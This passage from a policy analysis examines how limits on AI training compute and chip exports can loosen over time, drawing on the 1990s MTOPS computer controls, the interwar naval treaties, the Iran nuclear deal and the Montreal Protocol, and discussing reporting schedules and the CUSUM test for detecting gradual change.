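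Under a cap, training compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability would then stagnate, but also suggests that researchers facing a lasting limit might develop methods suited to smaller runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Epoch AI calculates from Gundlach's results that efficiency at a constant 10^23 FLOP improved 2.23 times a year. At that rate, a training run at a 10^25 FLOP cap could after two years match one that previously needed about five times as much compute. The yearly rate is extrapolated from experiments five orders of magnitude smaller, so it is weak evidence.

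For a cap that applies to everyone, a yearly gain by a factor of 2 to 6 seems the most defensible assumption, though it could easily be wrong. The gain may also arrive in jumps. In Gundlach's analysis, most of it came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so the effective limit also depends on who is training under it.

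### More chips and more sites

A limit on each chip's performance doesn't limit the total computing power someone can buy. By total processing performance (TPP), 6,700 H20s equal 1,000 H200s. The buyer pays for more hardware, electricity and networking, but can keep adding chips unless a separate rule caps the total, as the 50 percent volume limit does for H200s. Worldwide, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, while performance per dollar improves only 1.49-fold. More than half of the growth therefore comes from higher spending, which a per-chip limit doesn't restrict.

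Limits on the size of a site have a similar weakness, since several sites can share one training run. In ordinary training across many chips, each group of chips works on its own copy of the model, and the copies exchange updates after every step (one small batch of data), which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site run up to 500 steps between exchanges, which makes ordinary internet links usable. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two uses of these methods, distributed training, in which one company coordinates several distant data centres (as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5), and decentralised training, in which many independent owners contribute chips.

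Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest decentralised projects use about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest frontier runs. Their compute had grown 20-fold a year, but Epoch doubts that they will catch up this decade. Less frequent exchange between sites also wastes compute. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and Epoch extrapolates to a sixfold penalty at 10,000 sites.

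However, a network can be behind the frontier and still exceed a low treaty cap. The largest active network that Epoch found, Covenant AI's Templar, sustained about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At that speed it would pass the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft's ban begins in 13 days. About 1,800 H100s running at half their peak could do the same, and they could be split among 114 sites with 16 chips each, the number that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored.

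Inspectors would have trouble finding such a run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade if these methods keep scaling. Kryś and colleagues reply that the methods change where the chips can be without reducing how many a developer needs, so export controls stay relevant. They are right about a country's total supply of chips, but their point helps less with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a run that size needs little hardware.

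### Computing that the count leaves out

A cap on training compute doesn't limit how long a finished model may work on each question. Reasoning models use extra compute while answering to give better answers. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much from this on two science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. On such tests, a model trained at a cap of 10^25 FLOP could perform like an earlier one trained with 10^26. The developer then pays for the extra compute at every use. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of it might require large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

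The line between training and use has also blurred. Developers now train models by having them attempt many problems, scoring the attempts and adjusting the models accordingly. In one decentralised project, INTELLECT-2, producing the attempts took about four times as much compute as the adjusting, so a cap that counted only the adjusting would miss about four fifths of the compute. Researchers who report a distilled model's training compute often leave out the compute used for the larger model it was distilled from. According to a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research computing.

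Shorter number formats can also loosen a limit on chip performance. Because TPP weights operations by their bit length, a chip just under the January 2026 threshold of 21,000 can perform about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 5,200 trillion 4-bit ones. If developers learned to train equally well with 4-bit numbers, the same threshold would permit four times as many useful operations. A FLOP cap doesn't loosen in this way because it counts every operation equally. But if a developer trained with 8-bit numbers on H100s, an inspector who calculated the run's size from chip-hours at 16-bit speed would find only half the operations.

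### Looser in absolute terms, tighter relative to the frontier

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a cap set at the size of today's largest training run would be 1/25 the size of the largest uncapped run in two years. If everyone shared the same algorithms, a capped developer would get 9 or 36 times as much out of its compute by then, but would still be behind the largest uncapped developer by a factor of 25.

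This disadvantage is easier to interpret as a delay. A capped developer needs ln(r) ÷ ln(a) years to reach what the frontier can do today, where r is the frontier's compute divided by the cap and a is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. For r = 25, the delay is 2.9 years at a = 3, 1.8 years at a = 6 and 1.2 years at a = 16. An export control that seems very strict when measured in chips may therefore delay rivals by little more than a year if they can copy efficiently.

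The right comparison depends on the purpose of the limit. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous systems should track what developers can build under the cap. A widening gap between those systems and ones trained with more compute elsewhere doesn't make them any safer. If the danger is that small groups will build such systems, the treaty should track the least compute anyone has used to reach a given capability. For an export control meant to preserve a lead, relative computing power and the delay matter more. Kessler's argument that controls should evolve with technology makes sense for preserving a lead, but it wouldn't justify raising a safety cap.

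### Limits that move on their own

A government can also define the limit relative to the state of the art, so that it rises as chips improve. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) write in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that before 2022 the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. They say the second Trump administration was reportedly planning to return to something similar by selling China chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art".

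Under that formula, each new American chip raises the limit 18 months after its release. The B300, with a TPP of about 60,000, was already on the market in January 2026, so the formula would allow its export by July 2027 at the latest. The permitted TPP would then be almost three times the present threshold of 21,000, without BIS publishing anything.

Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead limit the performance of exported chips to that of the best chip China makes in commercial quantities, and would also cap the number exported. By their figures, the H200 has 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C. That implies a limit of about 12,000 TPP, which would exclude the H200. If Huawei keeps to its published plans, the limits set by the two formulas could still differ by a factor of five in mid-2027.

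John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposes letting chip exports continue only while American data centres have at least ten times as much AI computing power as China's. If American computing power doubled, the amount China was allowed would double too. The relative lead would be unchanged, but Chinese developers could do twice as much computing.

A treaty cap would have to be divided by a every year to keep its effective level constant. A cap that started at 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 10^24 after two years if a = 3, but to about 4 × 10^22 if a = 16. Parties that disagreed about a would also disagree about where to set the cap, so regular tests of the best models trained just below it would be a better guide than a fixed formula.

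| Limit | What loosens it without a new decision | What an observer must track |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on training | better algorithms and data, more computing in use | capability of the best models trained under the cap |
| Fixed limit per chip | larger purchases, shorter number formats | number of chips shipped and the formats developers train in |
| 18 months behind the best US chip | each American chip launch | launch dates and TPP |
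| Equal to China's best chip | each better Chinese chip made in volume | Chinese chip performance and output |
| 10-to-1 ratio of total computing power | growth of the American stock | both countries' total stocks, including smuggled chips |

The 18-month rule is the easiest of the moving limits to follow, because launch dates and datasheets are public, and the ratio is the hardest. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the true ratio in April 2026 was probably between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, so Moolenaar's rule might have either allowed or forbidden exports. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from the administration's 200,000 chips to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Moolenaar suggests that intelligence agencies update the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that one wrong estimate would then determine a year of orders, and that the chips would remain in use for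 years after anyone corrected it.

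## What happened to earlier limits on computers, warships and uranium

In the 1990s, the United States required companies to get a licence to sell computers above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia. Each new generation of ordinary processors put more computers above the limit, and the government raised it seven times in about eight years. This limit is the closest precedent for today's chip controls, and it is unusually well documented because Congress required the president to justify the later increases.

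The other three cases are limits that bound several governments: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### A computer limit that rose almost a thousandfold

The controls measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, with a formula that combined the peak speeds of its processors. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limit back to 1992, when the Commerce Department required a licence to export computers faster than 195 MTOPS. The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

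*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), from the Bureau of Export Administration (BIS's name until 2002), then sorted countries into four tiers. According to Senate testimony by a congressional auditor (Johnson, 2000), Tier 3 consisted of 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one above 7,000.

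The bureau expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and it saw a significant number of strategic uses at 10,000 MTOPS and above. The civilian limit therefore lay above the levels officials thought they couldn't control and below those they most wanted to control. Six years later, the limit was 19 times the level at which those strategic uses began.

| Announced | Civilian buyers in tier 3 needed a licence above (MTOPS) | Increase | Exporters had to give advance notice above (MTOPS) |
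|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | | no such duty |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times | no such duty |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 4.7 times | 2,000, after a law of November 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times | 6,500 from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times | 12,500 from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times | 28,000 from February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3 times | 85,000 from March 2001 |
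| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times | 190,000 from March 2002 |

Five of the increases came within thirty months, after the Clinton administration promised in July 1999 to review the limit every six months. Each was no larger than about threefold, but together they multiplied the 1996 civilian limit by 27. The limit for military buyers rose even more, from 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in six years, because the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) removed their separate, lower limit. Weapons projects and some military users were still covered by other rules.

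In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, added up seven revisions since 1993 and found that together they had raised the limit nearly thousandfold. Anyone who compared each new limit only with the previous one would have seen a series of moderate updates.

### What Congress asked to be told

According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), Congress intervened after reports that Russia and China had evaded the controls and obtained American supercomputers for military research, including at nuclear weapons laboratories. One Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The 1996 rule had left exporters to decide whether a customer was civilian, which GAO noted in *Export Controls* (1998) is particularly difficult in China.

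The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 became law in November 1997. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the relevant sections as Congress later amended them. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department then had 24 hours to pass the notice to the departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the arms control agency. The exporter needed a licence only if one of them objected in writing within ten days.

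The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level, but only after sending a report to four congressional committees and waiting. The report had to cover whether other countries sold computers with performance between the old and new levels, every militarily significant use of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security. The wait was originally 180 days, but Congress cut it to 60 in October 2000.

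Congress had no veto during this period. It could have stopped an increase only by passing a new law in time, and every increase in the table took effect.

The waiting period also delayed little, because it applied to the level for advance notice and not to the level for licences. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the civilian licence limit from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS immediately, on 3 August, but kept the notice level at 2,000 until the following January. The delay still had some effect, because officials could object to individual sales in those months.

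Even the advance notice requirement ended in March 2001, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) set the notice level equal to the licence level, at 85,000 MTOPS. Exporters above that level had to apply for a licence, and exporters below it no longer had to give notice. The previous increase had taken effect only 22 days earlier, after a 180-day wait, so the notice level rose from 12,500 to 85,000 MTOPS in about three weeks.

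Shortening the wait also changed when Congress heard from its auditors at GAO, which the law required to assess each proposed change. GAO published a report on the legal requirements for these justifications on 5 November 1999, eleven weeks before the notice level rose to 6,500. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), which reviewed the increase to 28,000, also came out about ten weeks before the new notice level took effect. Under the 60-day rule, the increase to 190,000 applied from 3 March 2002, but GAO's review did not appear until 2 August, when companies had already been free to export without a licence for five months.

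### Where the computers went

The 1997 law also required the Commerce Department to check every computer above the notice level after delivery. In fiscal year 1998 it checked 104 of 390, about 27 percent, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). Commerce described all 104 results as favourable. These results offer limited reassurance because officials could only check places they could enter, and the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* noted that China was refusing all such checks when the law passed.

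China agreed to visits in 1998 but kept control of the schedule. In January 2002, a Commerce official testified that more than 700 checks in China were outstanding. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that this backlog included computers that were by then too slow to need controls.

The law had made that problem likely by fixing the level for checks at 2,000 MTOPS, however fast computers became. In the Congressional Record (1997), a senator warned that within a year a computer that fast would be in "the local computer store". In October 1999 Congress let the level for checks rise along with the level for notices, which spared officials from inspecting ordinary machines. But each increase in the limit then also reduced what the government knew about the computers it had just released. Once the notice and licence levels met, exporters stopped filing delivery reports for computers below that level,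 as the rule in the Federal Register (2002) confirms.

### GAO's criticism and the government's reply

GAO complained for years that the government hadn't worked out what it was trying to prevent. *Export Controls* (1998) found that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had not identified how countries of concern could use fast computers for defence, or at what speeds. Two years later, GAO couldn't assess the July 1999 increase in the computer speed threshold because the administration had justified it by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", terms that neither law nor regulation defined.

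GAO's harshest review concerned the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. The president's report relied on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May only Unisys was producing such a server. Some of the others had no plans to make one because it lacked software and customers. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability because, officials said, the industry had made its case informally. A letter from an industry coalition had prompted the revision.

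The report was also weak on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department study had concluded that computers rated at 10,000 MTOPS or more would be significantly useful to China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control.

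Exporters were losing almost no sales to the existing limit. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them, including six for China. Raising the limit therefore mainly spared companies paperwork and delay, but the government lost the information that the applications had provided.

The administration replied that it could no longer enforce the old limits because mass-market processors kept getting faster and buyers could link many cheap machines into a cluster. The State Department conceded that the president's report had gaps but thought they didn't change this conclusion. GAO had reported in December 2000 that clustering had made the controls ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. In 2002 GAO gave more weight to the difficulties of clustering, citing an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that found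 clusters inferior to single high-performance machines.

The reply is convincing for the lower limits. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limits would have required licences for office equipment. The reply is much weaker for the last increase, to 190,000 MTOPS. That was about 16 times the speed of the fastest of those desktops, and only one of the ten named companies sold the server that supposedly made the old limit pointless. Officials were probably right about where the market was going, but they raised the limit a year or more before it got there.

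Nobody knows what the increases did for Chinese or Russian weapons programmes. The law and the Defense Department's own directive called for regular assessments of the cumulative effect of such exports, but GAO found that the department hadn't completed them. After the departments ignored its earlier recommendations, GAO suggested that Congress require a full justification before any further change. Congress didn't reverse any of the increases, but it left the 1997 law in place, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

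### A larger increase inside a change of unit

The government gave up MTOPS in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted operations on short numbers, which overstated some computers' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. It also treated clusters of cheap processors too much like the specialised machines that mattered most to the military. (Today's TPP includes short-number operations again, because AI relies on them.)

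The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second)

Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, have a weight of 0.9, and other processors have a weight of 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, which allowed about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second on a vector machine and 2.5 trillion on a non-vector one.

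These figures can't be compared directly with 190,000 MTOPS, but a known machine allows a rough conversion. Early Itanium chips performed about 3 to 4 billion 64-bit operations a second. A server with 32 of them, the type used to justify the 190,000 MTOPS limit, would score between 0.03 and 0.04 on the new scale. The limit for ordinary servers therefore rose by a factor of roughly 20, more than in any of the seven earlier revisions.

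BIS openly stated that the new level removed controls from lower-end, widely available systems, and it pointed to Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers. The president had sent Congress the required report in February. Still, a reader with only the old and new numbers could not have told how far the limit had moved, or even in which direction. BIS also admitted in the same rule that it had repeatedly overlooked a related 500 MTOPS level elsewhere in the regulations while raising the main one.

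### Warships heavier than their declared tonnage

Warship limits in the 1920s also relied on a single number, tonnage, but navies declared it themselves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. According to the U.S. Navy, it set the tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty also limited individual aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons, with an exception for up to two of 33,000 tons (FCDO, 1924).

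The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a navy could build. *Treaty Cruiser* describes how navies soon decided that nothing smaller was worth building, and how a race in cruisers replaced the race in battleships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then limited the number of cruisers with the larger guns to 18 for the United States, 15 for the British Commonwealth and 12 for Japan.

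Designers then struggled to fit the armour, engines and guns that their admirals wanted into 10,000 tons. Several countries exceeded the limit. Italy's Zara-class and Japan's Takao-class cruisers both weighed well over 11,000 tons, although Japan declared less than 10,000 for its ships. Historians' figures vary, but the excess was generally between 10 and 20 percent. Some of it resulted from miscalculations during construction, which the governments then concealed. The United States stretched the rules more openly. It listed each of its two Lexington-class carriers at 33,000 tons, leaving out 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack that it claimed was allowed under a clause on rebuilding older ships.

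The naval treaties gave nobody a right to inspect, but governments could do some checking because they had to tell each other a new ship's displacement, length, beam and draught. A ship displaces its own weight in water, so an engineer can estimate its weight from the dimensions of the hull. A government that understated the weight therefore had to understate the draught too. The British navy's chief designer reportedly said the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying when naval intelligence gave him the declared tonnage of their Mogami class.

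The British got better evidence by accident in August 1936, when an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser Gorizia and she had to enter a British dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs. There they could establish that she was far over the limit. By then she had been in service for more than four years.

Little followed, because the treaties had no penalty for an overweight ship and were already failing. Japan had given notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. A new treaty in 1936 kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships but let members exceed it, after giving notice, if a country outside the treaty did. Japan refused to disclose what it was building. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France raised their limit to 45,000 tons.

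Hidden tonnage probably did less damage to the naval limits than Japan's departure. An extra 1,500 tons made a cruiser better protected or better armed, but it changed the balance between fleets far less than unlimited building did. Naval officers had suspected the cheating, but they lacked proof they could use and a remedy short of abandoning the treaty.

### Iran's departures from the 2015 nuclear deal

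The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers had inspectors, which the naval treaties lacked. Iran could keep up to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, and could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had daily access to the main enrichment plants and used cameras, seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

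The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits in steps, announcing each one. It argued that the deal allowed it to suspend its commitments if others didn't keep theirs. The IAEA confirmed on 1 July 2019 that Iran's stockpile had passed the limit, and a week later that enrichment had gone above 3.67 percent. In the following months Iran dropped its limits on centrifuge research and resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant where the deal prohibited it.

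| Enrichment level | IAEA confirmation | Share of the separation work for 90 percent already done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67 percent | permitted by the deal | about 64 percent |
| 4.5 percent | July 2019 | about 69 percent |
| 20 percent | 4 January 2021 | about 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 17 April 2021 | about 98 percent |

The last column is a standard calculation of the effort needed to enrich uranium to 90 percent, the usual level for weapons, if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Most of that effort goes into the first few percent. The step to 20 percent therefore brought Iran much closer to weapons-grade material than one would guess from the number, while the step from 3.67 to 4.5 percent was as small as it looked. The size of the stockpile also mattered, since a gram of uranium at 60 percent is too little for a weapon.

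The IAEA reported these steps within days, whereas its general goals for detecting a diversion range from a month to a year. However, Iran wanted the other parties to notice, because it was using the steps to press for relief from sanctions. The quick reports show that inspectors with good access can promptly confirm an announced change, but they are weaker evidence that inspectors would have found a concealed one.

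That access shrank in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the extra transparency measures in the deal. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear sites and measure the uranium there. Cameras at other sites, including workshops that made centrifuge parts, kept recording for a time, but Iran withheld the footage. In June 2022 it removed many of the cameras. The IAEA said afterwards that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was producing and could not reconstruct the missing record. Inspectors still caught changes at the plants they could enter. In January 2023, for example, an unannounced inspection at Fordow found that Iran had changed how two groups of centrifuges were connected without declaring it, and samples contained particles enriched to almost 84 percent.

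The other governments had a strong response available from the start. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, any party could report serious non-performance, and the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia or China alone couldn't block the sanctions' return. The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, but most Council members said it had lost the right by leaving the deal.

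Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not press it while they looked for a negotiated solution. They did not trigger the return of UN sanctions until 28 August 2025, more than six years after the first confirmed breach. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, and inspectors had lost access to the stockpile. The sanctions came back into force in late September, although Iran, Russia and China disputed their legality.

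It isn't obvious that the three governments should have acted sooner. Restoring the sanctions would have destroyed what was left of the deal, including the inspections, and they hoped that Iran would reverse its steps if Washington returned to the deal. But the deal had no smaller penalties, and restoring the sanctions was so drastic that no single breach seemed to justify it, whether a stockpile a few kilograms over the limit or enrichment at 4.5 percent.

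### A treaty that the parties kept tightening

Limits on the same kind of quantity can also tighten. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the CFCs once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. It originally required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end both by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They later added other chemicals, most recently, in 2016, HFCs, which don't harm ozone but warm the climate.

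The treaty's limits are fairly easy to tighten. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can change the limits for chemicals already listed, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the other parties. The change binds every party without new ratification. CFC producers also had less reason to resist than chipmakers do, since several of them could sell the substitutes.

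The parties did relax some limits, but in a way outsiders could follow. When industrial countries had to give up methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its baseline use. Each exemption specified a quantity, a purpose and a year. To renew an exemption, a government had to apply again with new evidence. Over the next decade, the American exemptions shrank to almost nothing.

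The protocol also had a serious failure of detection. Countries had reported no significant production of CFC-11, a chemical used in foam, since 2010. In May 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and their colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Environmental investigators and later air measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

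Scientists took about five years to notice the problem, but most of it was dealt with in only one or two. They succeeded because they could sample the air without anyone's permission and compare the results with the production that governments declared. Computing leaves no such trace in the air, so the nearest equivalent would be an independent count of the chips that factories produce.

### Failures to notice and failures to act

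Governments or auditors usually knew about changes made openly in time to respond. The computer rules were public, GAO had explained what was wrong with the reasoning behind them, and inspectors had measured Iran's uranium. Governments mostly failed to respond or chose not to. Congress had given itself time to read about an increase in the computer limits but no easy way to stop it, and the European governments were reluctant to use the remedy they had.

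Detection failed when the important facts lay in another country and could be learned only with its cooperation. American officials couldn't establish where many computers in China had ended up. The British learned the weight of an Italian cruiser only because of an accident, and the IAEA could no longer count Iran's new centrifuges after losing the camera records. A chip treaty would face the same difficulty inside data centres, whereas a change in published US export rules would be easier to detect, as the MTOPS increases were.

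The computer and Iran cases also show the two problems making each other worse. Each increase in the MTOPS limit eliminated some of the reports that could have supported a later objection. In Iran, inspectors lost access while governments were still deciding how to respond to breaches they had already confirmed. A detection system that works at the first change may therefore no longer work after several more.

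These cases can't show how often limits erode. The first three are here because something went wrong with them, and the fourth because it is a famous success. Limits that held for decades attract fewer auditors and historians, so even a careful search of the literature would find a disproportionate share of failures. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list every numerical limit of a given kind in advance, such as all the performance thresholds on the US control list in 1990, and track what happened to each.

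## How quickly gradual change must be found, and how statistics can find it

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act before users reach the limit. How much time remains depends on how close they are and how fast they are growing:

months left = ln(limit ÷ present level) ÷ ln(1 + monthly growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and growth of 5 percent counts as 0.05.

### The race between growth and checking

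Suppose a treaty caps a country's stock of AI chips. The stock is at 60 percent of the cap and grows 5 percent a month. The country will reach the cap in about 10.5 months (ln(1 ÷ 0.6) ÷ ln(1.05)).

Suppose the stock passed 60 percent the day after a quarterly report. The next report describes the stock three months later, and operators have six weeks to file it. Auditors need three months to confirm the figures, and governments take another three to decide what to do. That adds up to 10.5 months, so governments decide just as the stock reaches the cap.

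The detection delay accounts for seven and a half of those months and ends when someone able to act knows of the change. The decision takes the other three months. That estimate may be optimistic, since the European governments took six years to restore sanctions on Iran.

A trigger is a level, set in advance below the limit, at which a stated response begins. The table shows what faster reporting or a lower trigger would gain in this example, assuming the longest possible wait for the next report.

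| Reporting | Trigger (share of cap) | Months from trigger to decision | Stock at the decision (share of cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| quarterly, six weeks to file | 60 percent | 10.5 | 100 percent |
| monthly, six weeks to file | 60 percent | 8.5 | 91 percent |
| monthly, two weeks to file | 60 percent | 7.5 | 87 percent |
| quarterly, six weeks to file | 50 percent | 10.5 | 83 percent |

Monthly reporting leaves two months between the decision and the cap. Lowering the trigger to 50 percent leaves 3.7 months and requires no extra reports, but it would start audits of some countries that would never have reached the cap. Neither change shortens the audit or the decision, which together take six months.

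Growth may continue for a time even after a prompt decision. If chips already on order kept arriving at the same rate for six more months, the trigger would have to be set at 45 percent.

The example's growth rate of 5 percent a month, or 80 percent a year, is fairly modest compared with worldwide sales of AI computing power, which have been growing about 8 percent a month. At 8 percent a month, a stock would grow from 60 percent of the cap to the full cap in less than seven months. Better algorithms shorten the time further if the cap is meant to limit what developers can build. If a country's chip stock starts at 60 percent of the cap and grows 5 percent a month while algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would take only 3.6 months for that stock to do what a stock at the cap could have done at the start.

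The formula also assumes smooth growth. Opening one very large data centre can take a country from 60 to 100 percent of its cap in weeks, and no reporting schedule based on average growth would catch that in time. Inspectors would need to see orders and construction plans as well as installed chips.

### What nuclear inspectors count as timely

The IAEA faces the same race when it checks that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. It plans inspections around two estimates. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon if it had already built and tested everything else.

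The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary also lists timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | one month |
| the same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | the same | 1 to 3 weeks | one month |
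| the same, in irradiated fuel | the same | 1 to 3 months | three months |
| uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | one year |

According to the glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time, but the detection goal for the most dangerous material is one month, and a state could shape plutonium metal into weapon parts in ten days. The gap is somewhat narrower in practice because conversion time leaves out transport and final assembly. Monthly inspections are presumably a compromise between timely detection, cost and the intrusion plant operators will accept.

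The IAEA distinguishes abrupt from protracted diversion in the 2022 edition of its glossary. Abrupt diversion means taking a significant quantity in a single action, and inspectors look for it with interim inventory checks. Protracted diversion means taking small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, the time between two full stocktakes. Inspectors look for it by evaluating the accounts for the whole period.

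Computing has no fixed significant quantity, because fewer chips can do the same work if they run for longer. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, where the ban in MIRI's treaty draft begins, takes about 64 years on one H100 at half its peak speed. A violator would need 780 hidden H100s to finish it in a month, 260 in three months, or 64 in a year. Inspectors who came once a year would therefore have to notice 64 missing chips, while monthly inspectors could overlook a few hundred.

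That reasoning covers only abrupt diversion. Someone who removed 100 H100s at the start of every month would complete 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half months, with only 400 chips. Each removal would be far below the 780 chips that monthly inspectors were looking for, but inspectors who added up the losses would detect the diversion.

No physical fact determines a significant quantity for lawful loosening, so Congress or a treaty's members would have to choose the amount above which they want to make the decision themselves, such as a doubling of the computing power that a rule lets through. They could then use how fast a doubling could happen to work out how often they need reports.

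### Adding up changes from a fixed baseline

Comparing each new report with the last one works badly for detecting slow change. An inspector who investigates only jumps of more than 10 percent between monthly reports will never investigate a stock that grows 5 percent a month, although it will be 80 percent larger after a year. Increases in the old MTOPS limit on computers looked moderate because each was compared with the previous limit.

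Random variation makes the problem worse. Suppose each report varies around the true level with a standard deviation (the usual size of the scatter) of σ, and the true level rises by 0.2σ between reports. The difference between two neighbouring reports then includes a real rise of only 0.2σ but has a scatter of about 1.4σ, because both reports vary. This is true of every neighbouring pair, however many the inspector compares. If the inspector instead compares each report with a known, fixed baseline, the real rise after 15 reports is 3σ, while the scatter is still only σ.

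Comparing each report only with the last one also gives just one chance to notice a sudden but lasting change. If a licensing office becomes more generous in March, the March figure may look high next to February's, but April's will look normal next to March's. A moving baseline, such as the average of the past year, has the same weakness over a longer period, because the new figures gradually become part of it.

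Published limits contain no random variation, so an observer can measure loosening without statistics, by dividing today's limit by the original one. The result depends heavily on which limit counts as the original. For example, the H200 had much higher processing performance than the H20, but no higher than the older H800. Whoever keeps the record should choose the baseline date before anyone knows what result it will give, and should convert the old figures whenever the government changes the unit of measurement.

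A government that openly raises a limit will reasonably want later monitoring to start from the new level, since otherwise every report would set off an alarm about a change it had already approved. Monitors should also keep a running total of changes since the original baseline, because a total that restarted after each approval would not show the combined effect of several approved increases.

### The cumulative sum test

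Licence approvals, rented computing and installed chips do vary from report to report. For series like these, statisticians often use the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small deviations from a baseline until they are too large to be chance. Each new report updates a running sum, C:

new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + z − k)

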